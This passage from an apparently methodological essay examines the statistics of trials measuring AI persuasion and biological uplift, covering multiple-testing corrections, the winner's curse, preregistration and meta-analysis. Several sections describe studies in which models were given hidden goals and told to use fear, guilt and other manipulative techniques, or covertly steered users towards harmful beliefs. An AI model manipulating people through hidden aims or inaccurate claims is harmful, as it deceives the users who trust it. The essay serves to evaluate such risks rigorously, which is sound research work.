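Reliability is again the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences. In the second petition experiment described earlier, eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Roughly a third of the variance between these estimates was noise, which gives a reliability of 0.69. Adjusting for this noise lowers the highest estimate to about 22.5 points, raises the lowest to 17.3, and narrows the gap between the top two strategies from 2.5 points to 1.7.

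Shrinkage also makes false positives less likely, because it reduces the gap between two conditions by more than it reduces the gap's standard error. The ratio of the gap to its standard error is multiplied by √reliability, so it falls by 17% when reliability is 0.69 and by 55% when the estimates are mostly noise and reliability is 0.2. The correction is therefore stronger when the conditions look alike than when they clearly differ, whereas Bonferroni's threshold depends only on the number of tests.

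This approach works well for ranking dozens of prompts, or for estimating effects on hundreds of political issues with few participants each. With only four models, it is hard to estimate how much the true effects vary, and so how much shrinkage to apply. Shrinkage is also risky in safety testing, where researchers may be looking for the one combination of model and prompt that is far more manipulative than the rest. It would pull that combination's estimate towards those of the harmless ones.

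Holm is a better choice for a few claims that someone will act on, especially when one false positive would have serious consequences. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many prompts, when the researchers plan to test the promising ones again.

### The winner's curse

Researchers who test many conditions naturally want to report the best one. Its estimate will usually be too high, because a condition is more likely to come first if chance has helped it. This is the winner's curse. With eight equally persuasive combinations and 566 people in each, the top one will appear about 1.1 points better than it is, on average. With 100 combinations of 150 people, the exaggeration is 3.7 points. (Both figures assume a standard deviation of 30 and a first rating that has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one.)

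The same thing happens when researchers report only significant results. The invented trial with 500 people per arm has 24% power to detect a true effect of 2 points. An estimate has to exceed 3.1 points to be significant, so the significant estimates in the right direction average about 4 points, twice the true effect.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that the bias shrinks as each experiment gets more participants, but not as the number of experiments grows. Averaging the winners of a thousand small experiments therefore gives a very precise estimate that is still biased.

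A simple remedy is to choose the winner with one half of the data and estimate its effect with the other half, so that luck in the first half doesn't affect the estimate. But *Valuing Winners* (2026), a comparison of methods for correcting this bias, points out that splitting the sample doesn't guarantee that researchers pick the true best condition, and that it widens the confidence interval. Using half the data makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

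Cross-fitting recovers some of this loss. Researchers choose a winner on the first half and estimate its effect on the second, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. If the two halves produce different winners, the average describes how well the method of choosing works rather than the effect of any one condition. Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the winner's estimate back towards the others.

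Hackenburg and colleagues used cross-fitting in *Levers* to estimate how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal information. They trained a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict the average attitude change for each combination. The prediction for each conversation came from a version of the model that had not been trained on it. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, less than 1% of those available, and calculated their actual effect.

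The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, it was 26.5 points, compared with 15.2 for the average condition. The selected conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

Cross-fitting rules out the winner's curse as an explanation for the 6.5-point advantage. The 15.9 figure is still uncertain by roughly 2 points either way because it comes from only 500 conversations. It also may not describe any single chatbot, because the conversations could come from several combinations.

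The researchers reported the observed effect of those conversations rather than the predicted one, which matters because predicted effects can be too large. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which estimates from an accurate predictive model greatly exaggerate the gains from a new policy, even with random assignment and a split sample.

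### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and had far more results to test than most trials. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

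The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the explicit condition, the AI had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the goal-only condition, the AI had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive people or invent information. The control group read one-sided information on cards instead of talking to an AI.

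Participants in the policy experiments discussed topics such as facial recognition by police. Those in the finance experiments divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and those in the health experiments chose between two fictional supplements. Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. People who started out opposed to the AI's goal could switch sides. For the rest, a belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

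Participants then decided whether to take each of two actions, one of which appeared to reduce their bonus. The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. A dagger marks a difference from the cards that was significant after correction.

| Domain and outcome | Explicit | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56%† | 55%† | 47% |
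| Policy: switched sides | 49%† | 46%† | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40%† | 39%† | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49%† | 42%† | 17% |
| Finance: switched sides | 65%† | 62%† | 35% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 62%† | 60%† | 52% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50%† | 58% |
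| Health: switched sides | 55%† | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues first ran 24 chi-squared tests, which check whether the share of people with an outcome differs between groups. Half of these tests compared conditions and the other half countries. They then tested pairs of conditions and pairs of countries, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

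Of the 36 comparisons between conditions, 17 were significant. With a false discovery rate of 5%, about one of these would be a false positive on average. A Bonferroni or Holm correction would leave 11 significant. The strong effects in finance would stay significant, but the two significant differences between an AI and the cards in health would not. In one of those two, the AI in the goal-only condition strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did.

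Akbulut and colleagues describe the AI as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, but the cards account for much of this difference. The cards strengthened beliefs for 58% of people in the health domain and 17% in the finance domain. In the explicit condition, the AI strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The researchers acknowledge that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been especially convincing.

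All 12 tests between countries were significant, and the researchers conclude from this that results may not generalize from one region to another. The tests show that outcome rates differed between India, the UK and the US when the conditions in each country were combined. They don't show that the AI's effect differed, because Indian participants might have donated more often in every condition. The researchers would need to test whether the AI's advantage over the cards varied between countries. The policies, funds and payments also differed between countries.

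Testing each outcome separately can also hide a consistent pattern. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's messages contained a manipulative technique in the explicit condition, compared with 8.8% in the goal-only condition. Akbulut and colleagues often found no significant difference in outcomes between the two, and suggest that more manipulation doesn't necessarily bring more success.

However, the explicit condition had the higher rate for all 12 outcomes in the table, sometimes by a tiny margin. The six belief outcomes are easy to combine because they come from six separate groups of people. The average advantage of the explicit condition, weighted by precision, is about 6 percentage points (interval 4 to 8). Leaving out health, where the gaps were largest, reduces this to 4 points (1 to 6). The instructions to manipulate therefore made the AI more effective on average, although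 they may also have changed things about the conversations other than the number of manipulative techniques.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested correlations between individual techniques and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Eight techniques and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, of which chance would make one or two significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on an out-group with more. The researchers reasonably present this analysis as exploratory. The AI may also have appealed to fear and guilt when people were resisting, so these correlations don't show which techniques work.

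The researchers explain their methods in detail but don't mention a preregistration, so readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the rule for counting a belief as strengthened, or the set of comparisons to correct for, before seeing the data. This matters little for the largest effects, since no plausible choice would remove a rise from 17% to 49%, but more for the health results, which already depend on the method of correction.

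### Can a correction hide a danger?

OpenAI's 2024 trial of whether AI increases biological risk, which had 100 participants, led to a dispute over whether correcting for many tests can hide an effect that matters for safety. This is a real concern in a trial of that size. If researchers split 100 people evenly between two arms, they have 70% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation in a single test. If they measure ten outcomes and apply a Bonferroni correction, their power for each one falls to 38%.

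Vaccaro and colleagues side with the critics on the general question, arguing that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks and recommending lenient ones. They also want researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals, so readers who disagree about the correction can apply their own standard. Akbulut and colleagues' study comes close to this. They used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method and published odds ratios with intervals and the underlying counts, but not the raw p-values for their comparisons.

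Leniency also leads to false alarms. With ten independent outcomes and no correction, a trial of an AI that has no effect would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. A company that often sees false alarms has an excuse to ignore the next alarm, but researchers can check an alarm with a second trial.

It is better to design the trial so that the dispute doesn't arise. If the researchers name one main outcome in advance, or combine the ten outcomes into a single score, they can run one test at the usual threshold without correction. If they need ten separate tests, about 107 people per arm would restore 80% power under a Bonferroni correction, compared with 63 for a single test.

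Researchers don't need to correct for multiple tests if they will call a model safe only when an equivalence test shows a negligible effect on every one of the ten outcomes. They can run each test at 5%, because a dangerous effect on any outcome has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. Extra outcomes make this standard harder to meet, so researchers have no incentive to add more in the hope that one succeeds.

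### What a preregistration has to fix

All of these corrections depend on knowing how many tests the researchers ran, or would have run if the first results had disappointed them. Researchers who preregister a study commit to their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before anyone sees the data, so readers can count the planned tests and tell which ones were added later.

In *Levers*, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered an analysis of whether larger models are more persuasive across all the models they tested. They later added separate analyses of the companies' own models and the identically trained ones, and labelled these as not preregistered. The weaker relationship among the companies' models therefore deserves more caution than the average gain from size across all models.

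A plan for an AI trial has to specify some things that a plan for testing a leaflet or a video doesn't, such as the exact version of the model. Two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, so an update halfway through a trial could create or erase an effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning the model version for this reason. The plan should also contain the full prompts, because small changes in wording can alter what a model does.

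Researchers need a rule for conversations that go wrong. In one conversation in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, Claude refused to persuade the participant and discussed both sides instead. One refusal among thousands makes no difference, but if a model refuses often, perhaps because of what certain participants write, excluding those conversations breaks the random assignment. Researchers can preregister that they will analyze every participant in their assigned arm.

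The stopping rule sets when recruitment ends. If researchers test their results after each 20% of the planned sample and stop as soon as a result is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

The plan should also define the outcome, including how answers will be scored. Chen, Kalla and Le's ranking on the minimum wage depended on whether they counted supporters or used the full five-point scale, but they had chosen the first method in their plan. Without a plan, a reader might wonder whether they had tried both and kept the more interesting ranking.

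Measures coded by an AI need particular care, because the choice of model, prompt and cut-off can all change the results. In *Levers*, GPT-4o picked out checkable claims in the messages, and a version of it with web search rated their accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and the AI's results correlated with theirs at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. *Levers* counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and found essentially the same pattern with the full scale.

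The measured accuracy of the AI judge in the DeepMind study depended heavily on the test cases. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples of manipulative techniques, but only 57% accurate on a harder set, mostly messages that an earlier version had flagged. A good plan would name the judge, include its prompt, and state how well it must agree with people on a representative sample before the researchers rely on it.

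Preregistration can't fix a weak design, such as a trial that has too few participants or covers only two issues. It also can't preserve a model that a company later changes or withdraws. For models whose inner workings are closed to outsiders, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that reproducing a study depends on logs, prompts and other records.

### Departing from the plan

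Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from their plan. Chen, Kalla and Le preregistered a fixed-effect average of each model's results across issues and sides, but they used a random-effects average instead to allow for differences between issues. They disclosed the change in a footnote and said their results were robust to it.

This was the right decision, because the planned intervals would have been much too narrow for a claim about political issues in general. It shows that following a plan exactly can be a mistake. The change also made their estimates look less certain, so they probably didn't make it to get a more impressive result.

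Other departures come from accidents. When the human advocate's video on the minimum wage failed to appear, Chen, Kalla and Le moved the people who had seen a blank page into the placebo group. This probably made little difference, since neither a blank page nor an unrelated video contains an argument about wages. But they also had to find their human comparison elsewhere, which they could not have anticipated when they wrote their plan.

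Readers can judge such changes only if the researchers report them. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers in this field often fail to report departures from their plans. A useful report of a change gives the original plan, the reason for the change and the results of both analyses. In their footnote, Chen, Kalla and Le give the first two and say that the results were robust.

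### Evidence for open research

One reason to fix plans in advance is that published findings often fail to hold up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites recent research in the social and behavioural sciences in which only about half of published claims replicated with new data. When other researchers reanalysed the original data, only about a third of their results closely matched the published ones. The reanalyses suggest that reasonable researchers can get different answers from the same data, which is a strong reason to preregister the analysis as well as the hypothesis.

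The same guidelines cite evidence that journals requiring authors to share their data publish more reproducible results. None of these findings measures the effect of preregistration. Researchers who share their data or preregister may also be more careful in other ways, so without random assignment, comparing their work with other researchers' wouldn't show whether these practices improved the results.

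Preregistration also doesn't prevent or reveal ordinary mistakes. About a quarter of articles in fields that require researchers to share data and code contain significant coding errors, according to research cited in the guidelines. Akbulut and colleagues corrected their correlations between manipulative techniques and outcomes after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. Other researchers can find such errors if they have the data and code.

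### Registering hazardous studies in private

Publishing a full plan can be risky when a trial tests whether AI helps people cause serious harm. The plan might describe a dangerous task in detail or reveal which prompts get past a model's safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run secure registries for these studies. Only approved people could read the plans, and independent reviewers would check the methods before data collection began.

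This would give auditors most of what a public registry offers, and the review might reveal that a trial is too small while there is still time to enlarge it. But the public could not see which trials a company had started and never reported. A registry could reduce this problem by listing each trial's sponsor and expected end date while keeping its contents secret.

The institutes also do their own research. Several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked on *Levers*, for example. Someone outside the institute would have to review its plans for the review to be independent.

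## Small trials, null results and pooled studies

Many trials of AI influence are too small to detect the effects they were designed to measure. Their significant results tend to overstate the effect, and their null results (those that aren't significant) often don't rule out a large one. Pooling several small trials can help, but only if researchers publish every trial regardless of its result.

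### Why significant results from small trials are too large

The winner's curse, which makes significant estimates too large on average, is worst in small trials. Their standard errors are large, so a modest effect reaches significance only when chance exaggerates it. Suppose an AI moves ratings by 3 points on average, the standard deviation is 30, and there is no first rating. With 200 people per arm, the standard error is also 3 points, so power is 17%. An estimate must be at least 5.9 points to be significant, and the significant estimates average 7.5 points, 2.5 times the true effect.

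The table shows how this changes with the size of the trial. The true effect is 3 points in every row.

| People per arm | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average size of significant estimates | Share of significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,570 | 80% | 2.1 points | 3.4 points | Almost none |
| 800 | 52% | 2.9 points | 4.2 points | Almost none |
| 200 | 17% | 5.9 points | 7.5 points | 0.9% |
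| 50 | 8% | 11.8 points | 14.4 points | 9% |

A wrong sign means the AI appears to lower support when it really raises it. This is rare unless the true effect is well below one standard error.

Small samples lead to exaggerated effects only when researchers publish, or readers notice, just the significant estimates. If researchers ran the trial with 200 people per arm many times and published every estimate, the average would be 3 points.

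An inflated estimate can also make the next trial too small. Researchers who planned a replication around the 7.5-point estimate would calculate that they need about 250 people per arm. If the true effect were 3 points, that replication would have only 20% power, so it would probably find no significant effect and appear to contradict the first trial.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people briefly debate either another participant or GPT-4 online. Everyone argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear uniforms, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. In half the debates, the opponent received information about the participant, including age, gender, education and politics. With three groups of topics, this made 12 conditions of 50 debates each,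 or 150 for each combination of opponent and access to information.

The main result is a ratio of odds, where the odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without that access (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The ends of the interval correspond to 56% and 72%, so GPT-4's advantage could be slight or large.

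This comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but in their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07. Personal information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. They now say they can't conclusively establish an advantage from personalization, probably because the trial had too little power.

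The evidence was weak even before the correction. The interval implies that the trial had 80% power only if personal information raised the odds by about 84% or more. In the much larger *Levers* trials, giving the AI personal information added 0.43 points to its effect, equivalent to raising the odds by about 3%. If the true effect in the debates was that small, a trial like this one would produce a significant result only about 5% of the time. To be significant, the estimate would have to show the odds rising by at least 53% or falling by a comparable amount, and about a third of significant results would point in the wrong direction.

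Personalization might work better in a debate than it did in the *Levers* conversations. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also found no advantage in an earlier large experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which compared GPT-4 messages tailored to people's personal attributes with generic ones. Both kinds of message were persuasive. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that the lack of an advantage doesn't show that personalization can't work, because they tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

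*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a personalized approach has strictly more options than a generic one, since an AI with personal information could always ignore it. This is a good reason to stop asking whether personalization can help at all, and to ask instead which kind works best and how much it adds. A narrow interval around the estimated effect could help answer those questions in a way that a significance test can't.

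Salvi and colleagues still claim in the corrected paper that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Human opponents with the information did slightly worse than those without it: the odds were 15.7% lower, with an interval from a fall of 42.2% to a rise of 23.0%. The claim depends on the gap between this change and GPT-4's improvement. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.05 for that gap, so the claim is barely better supported than the one they withdrew.

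Dividing the sample further makes the results even harder to interpret. For topics on which people held strong opinions, GPT-4's advantage over humans with the information was no longer significant, at 64.2% (−14.7% to 216.1%). That interval easily includes the overall figure of 81.2%, so there is no good evidence that strong opinions protected people.

### What a replication with 115 people can show

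In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. The AI had a harmful hidden aim in two of the six conditions, a prosocial hidden aim in two others and no hidden aim in the last two. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people.

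Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o and 15.8 with Gemini. The standardized effects were 0.148 and 0.167. Shen and colleagues conclude that belief change through covert steering "generalizes across frontier LLM architectures".

The 15.7 and 15.8 points are mean absolute shifts, which ignore direction. If one person moves from 60 to 70 and another from 60 to 50, the mean absolute shift is 10 points even though the average rating hasn't changed. People also rarely put a slider in the same place twice. In the GPT-4o experiment, changes had a standard deviation of about 22.4 points. A bell curve with that standard deviation, centred on zero, would give a mean absolute shift of 17.9 points, which is larger than the one observed.

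The mean absolute shift therefore can't show that either AI persuaded anyone, and the six conditions did not include a control group that had no relevant conversation. The two models' results could match simply because people use sliders in the same way whichever chatbot they talk to.

The standardized effects do take direction into account. They appear to be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which gives average changes of 3.3 points for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Gemini. With 115 people, the interval for Gemini's average runs from about −0.3 to 7.3 points. The difference between the two models' averages could be from −3.9 to 4.3 points, so Gemini's average might be close to zero or more than twice GPT-4o's.

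To find out whether an AI's hidden aim steers people, researchers have to compare conditions. Even precise averages across all participants would help little, because they combine people whose AI had a harmful aim, a prosocial one or none. Detecting a difference of 0.148 standard deviations between two conditions would take about 720 people in each. The replication had about 19 per condition, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.9 standard deviations, or 19 points.

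The main experiment provides better evidence of steering. When the AI had a harmful aim, the odds that people shifted towards the harmful belief were 2.01 times as high (p < 0.0001). Shen and colleagues describe this as twice as likely, but doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, raising it from 40% to 57%, for example. They report no such comparison for Gemini, and with 115 people they would have had about 40% power at best to detect the same odds ratio. Their replication supports the claim that ratings moved by about the same amount with both models, but it doesn't test whether hidden aims steer people equally well with both.

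### A null result from a biology laboratory

The small sample in Shen and colleagues' replication made two models look more alike than the data can establish, and a small sample in a safety trial can similarly make a harmful AI look harmless.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing harmless virus particles.

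Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. Two more successes in the AI arm would have reversed the direction of the result.

The abstract says that AI did not substantially increase completion of complex laboratory procedures. The main result can't support that claim because it doesn't rule out a rise to 17%, which would be substantial. It does rule out the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of an effect worth planning for. The interval is so wide that an equivalence test would fail for any reasonable bounds.

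Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per arm would give the trial 90% power, based on expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than either group thought. At the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. It would have needed about 400 people per arm for 80% power to detect a doubling. AI use in the internet arm can't explain the null result, because only four people in that arm reported using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

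The individual tasks give more information because more people succeeded at some of them. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (one-sided p = 0.059). After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that combined the tasks and allowed for differences in skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and about an 86% probability of being above 1.

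For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the same statistical model gives 1.32 because it also uses results from tasks on which the AI arm did better. Pooling tasks this way makes sense if AI helps about equally with each one. But the benefit may differ a lot between tasks, since the AI gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA.

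The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. That count overstates the evidence, because the same people contributed to every step and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. In a separate analysis of progress, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than harm to performance, but the trial rules out neither. It also used models from mid-2025, and companies have released more capable ones since.

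### Why run small trials at all?

Participants in the biology trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. A trial with 400 people per arm would have taken about 118,000 hours. Researchers who need experts or physical equipment often can't afford enough participants for 80% power. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, only three had more than 1,000 participants.

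One defence of small studies is that observing people closely can reveal things that success rates don't. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. All ten tried to make bacteria produce a protein, five using only the internet and five also using ChatGPT. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT finished all three days of work, compared with one without it. In a trial this small, a difference is statistically significant only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other.

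The observations were more useful. In preparatory work, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers who used a text version in the pilot complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for "description over power", with detailed records of where people get stuck and how they respond to the AI's mistakes. They recommend turning the findings into tests that researchers can quickly repeat on new models.

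Watching five people is often enough to find a common fault. If a fault affects 30% of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among five people is 83%. If it affects 1% of users, the chance is 5%. Seeing a fault shows that it can happen, but not how often it happens or whether it changes the outcome.

Differences in people's aptitude and motivation are a reason to recruit more of them, since a few unusually able volunteers in one arm can produce a large gap by chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues go too far when they argue that people differ so much in these ways that formal tests make no sense here. They do acknowledge that larger studies are more informative, other things being equal.

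Small trials can also contribute to a pooled estimate. Five trials like Hong and colleagues' would together have 765 participants, close to the 800 needed. They would have to use comparable tasks and outcomes, and all would have to report their results. Paskov and colleagues found that three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. If developers withhold trials because they reveal a dangerous capability, the published ones will make AI look less dangerous than it is. This would be the opposite of the usual bias towards publishing large effects.

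### Pooling trials of AI and human persuaders

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and supplied 12 estimates. The meta-analysis converted each estimate to Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size. A positive value means that the AI was more persuasive.

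Averaged over these studies, AI and human persuaders were about equally effective, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (−0.05 to 0.09). On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, that is about half a point, with an interval from roughly −1.3 to 2.5.

But the average combines very different comparisons. Some studies tested short messages written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, and others tested conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. The human persuaders and the outcomes also varied. Two of the estimates are based on people's ratings of how effective a message seemed, rather than changes in what they thought.

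I² measures how much of the variation between estimates comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. Here it was 76%. Because I² is a share, it doesn't measure how large the real differences are. If every study had ten times as many participants and the true effects stayed the same, I² would rise to about 97% because the estimates would have less sampling error.

The standard deviation of the true effects is more useful. It is about 0.11, by a rough calculation from the published interval and I². The true difference in another study of this kind could plausibly be from about −0.23 to 0.28, or from 6 points in favour of the human to 7.5 in favour of the AI. So even though the average is near zero, AI may be more or less persuasive than humans in a particular setting.

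This also helps reconcile the meta-analysis with later results. Hölbling and colleagues' search ended in May 2025, before Hackenburg and colleagues published their comparison of AI with canvassers and debaters. In that comparison, the AI led by 4.1 to 8.2 points, or about 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations, which is towards the top of the range. A recent model may well have a lead that large in a long conversation.

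When true effects vary this much, a random-effects average gives small studies a lot of weight. A comparison with 300 people counts about half as much as one with 4,511. If small studies were published only when they found something striking, they would distort the average.

Egger's test checks for publication bias by testing whether smaller studies find systematically different effects from larger ones. The p-value of 0.018 suggests that they do. A second method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the distribution and adds mirror images of those on the other side. It added none, and Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low.

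Neither method can establish much with 12 estimates, especially when the true effects vary. Hölbling and colleagues attribute most of the asymmetry to Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment, a small study with an unusually high estimate. They suggest personalization as the likely reason for that estimate, but after the correction it is at least as plausible that chance inflated it. The meta-analysis also left out four papers because the researchers couldn't obtain the statistics they needed, a large gap when only seven remained.

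Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the format or the subject explained why results varied between studies. None of these factors had a significant effect when tested separately. Single messages did 0.05 standard deviations worse than conversations (0.20 worse to 0.10 better). When the researchers put all three factors into one statistical model, that gap grew to 0.49, every factor became significant, and together they explained 82% of the variation between studies.

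The combined result looks much stronger than it is. The statistical model has six adjustable numbers, and each of the seven studies has its own combination of AI model, format and subject. The statistical model can therefore fit the seven study averages almost perfectly, whatever the real reasons for the differences. If one study happened to use weak human persuaders, that would show up as an effect of its AI model, format or subject. The statistical model also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted.

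The apparent advantage of conversation rests on very little evidence. GPT-4 is the only AI in the analysis with data for both formats. Its conversations come from Salvi and colleagues' experiment on political and social questions, and its single messages from a study of health stories. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, the statistical model has to rely on studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. One trial that randomly assigned people to a message or a conversation, from an AI or a human, would test the advantage more reliably than these 12 estimates can.

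## How a small average can hide a large effect on a few people

A person's treatment effect is the difference between the answer they would give after talking to an AI and the answer they would give without talking to one. A simple trial records only one of these answers for each person.

An average effect of 2 points on a 0–100 attitude scale can arise in very different ways. The AI might move everyone up by 2 points, or move one person in ten up by 20 points and leave everyone else unchanged. It might also move 55% of people up by 20 points and 45% down by 20.

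Yes-or-no answers leave the same ambiguity. Suppose 50% of people support a policy in the comparison arm and 52% support it in the AI arm. These shares would be the same whether the AI won over 2% of people and put off nobody, or won over 50% and put off 48%.

### One person in ten

Suppose one person in ten is susceptible and moves by 20 points, nobody else moves, and ratings have a standard deviation of 30. The average effect is then 2 points, and by the formula given earlier, a trial needs about 3,500 people per arm to detect it with 80% power. If researchers could identify the susceptible people beforehand, they would need only 36 of them per arm, because the effect on them is ten times as large and the required number falls with the square of the effect.

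If researchers can't recognize the group, they can still look at how widely the ratings vary. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis*, explain that a treatment with the same effect on everyone leaves the variance unchanged, so a difference in variance between the arms suggests that the effect varies. In the one-in-ten case, the variance in the AI arm is:

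variance = 30² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 936

The standard deviation rises from 30 to 30.6, about 2%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the standard error of the percentage change is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of people per arm. For 80% power, the 2% rise has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 20,000 people per arm.

| How the AI moves people | Standard deviation in the AI arm | People per arm to detect the change in standard deviation |
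|---|---|---|
| Everyone by 2 points | 30.0 | No change to detect |
| One in ten by 20 points | 30.6 | 20,400 |
| 55% up by 20 points, 45% down by 20 | 36.0 | 240 |

A trial with 3,500 people per arm would almost certainly detect large gains and losses that nearly cancel, but it would have only about 21% power to detect the susceptible tenth. If the susceptible group were one person in a hundred, the average effect would be 0.2 points, and detecting it would take about 350,000 people per arm. A trial that enrolled only members of that group would still need just 36 people per arm.

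These figures also assume that susceptibility is unrelated to people's starting opinions. If the susceptible tenth started out 10 points less favourable than everyone else, the AI would leave them 10 points more favourable than everyone else, and the variance would be exactly the same in both arms. Equal variances therefore don't prove that an AI affects everyone equally.

Mills and colleagues give the example of a trial of online psychotherapy for depression, which helped people with severe depression the most and so brought the scores closer together. After four months, the standard deviation of the scores was 11.2 with the therapy and 13.5 without it. Only 210 people were left in the trial, so this was weak evidence of a difference in spread. An AI that argues for a policy could have a similar effect, because opponents of the policy have more room to move towards supporting it.

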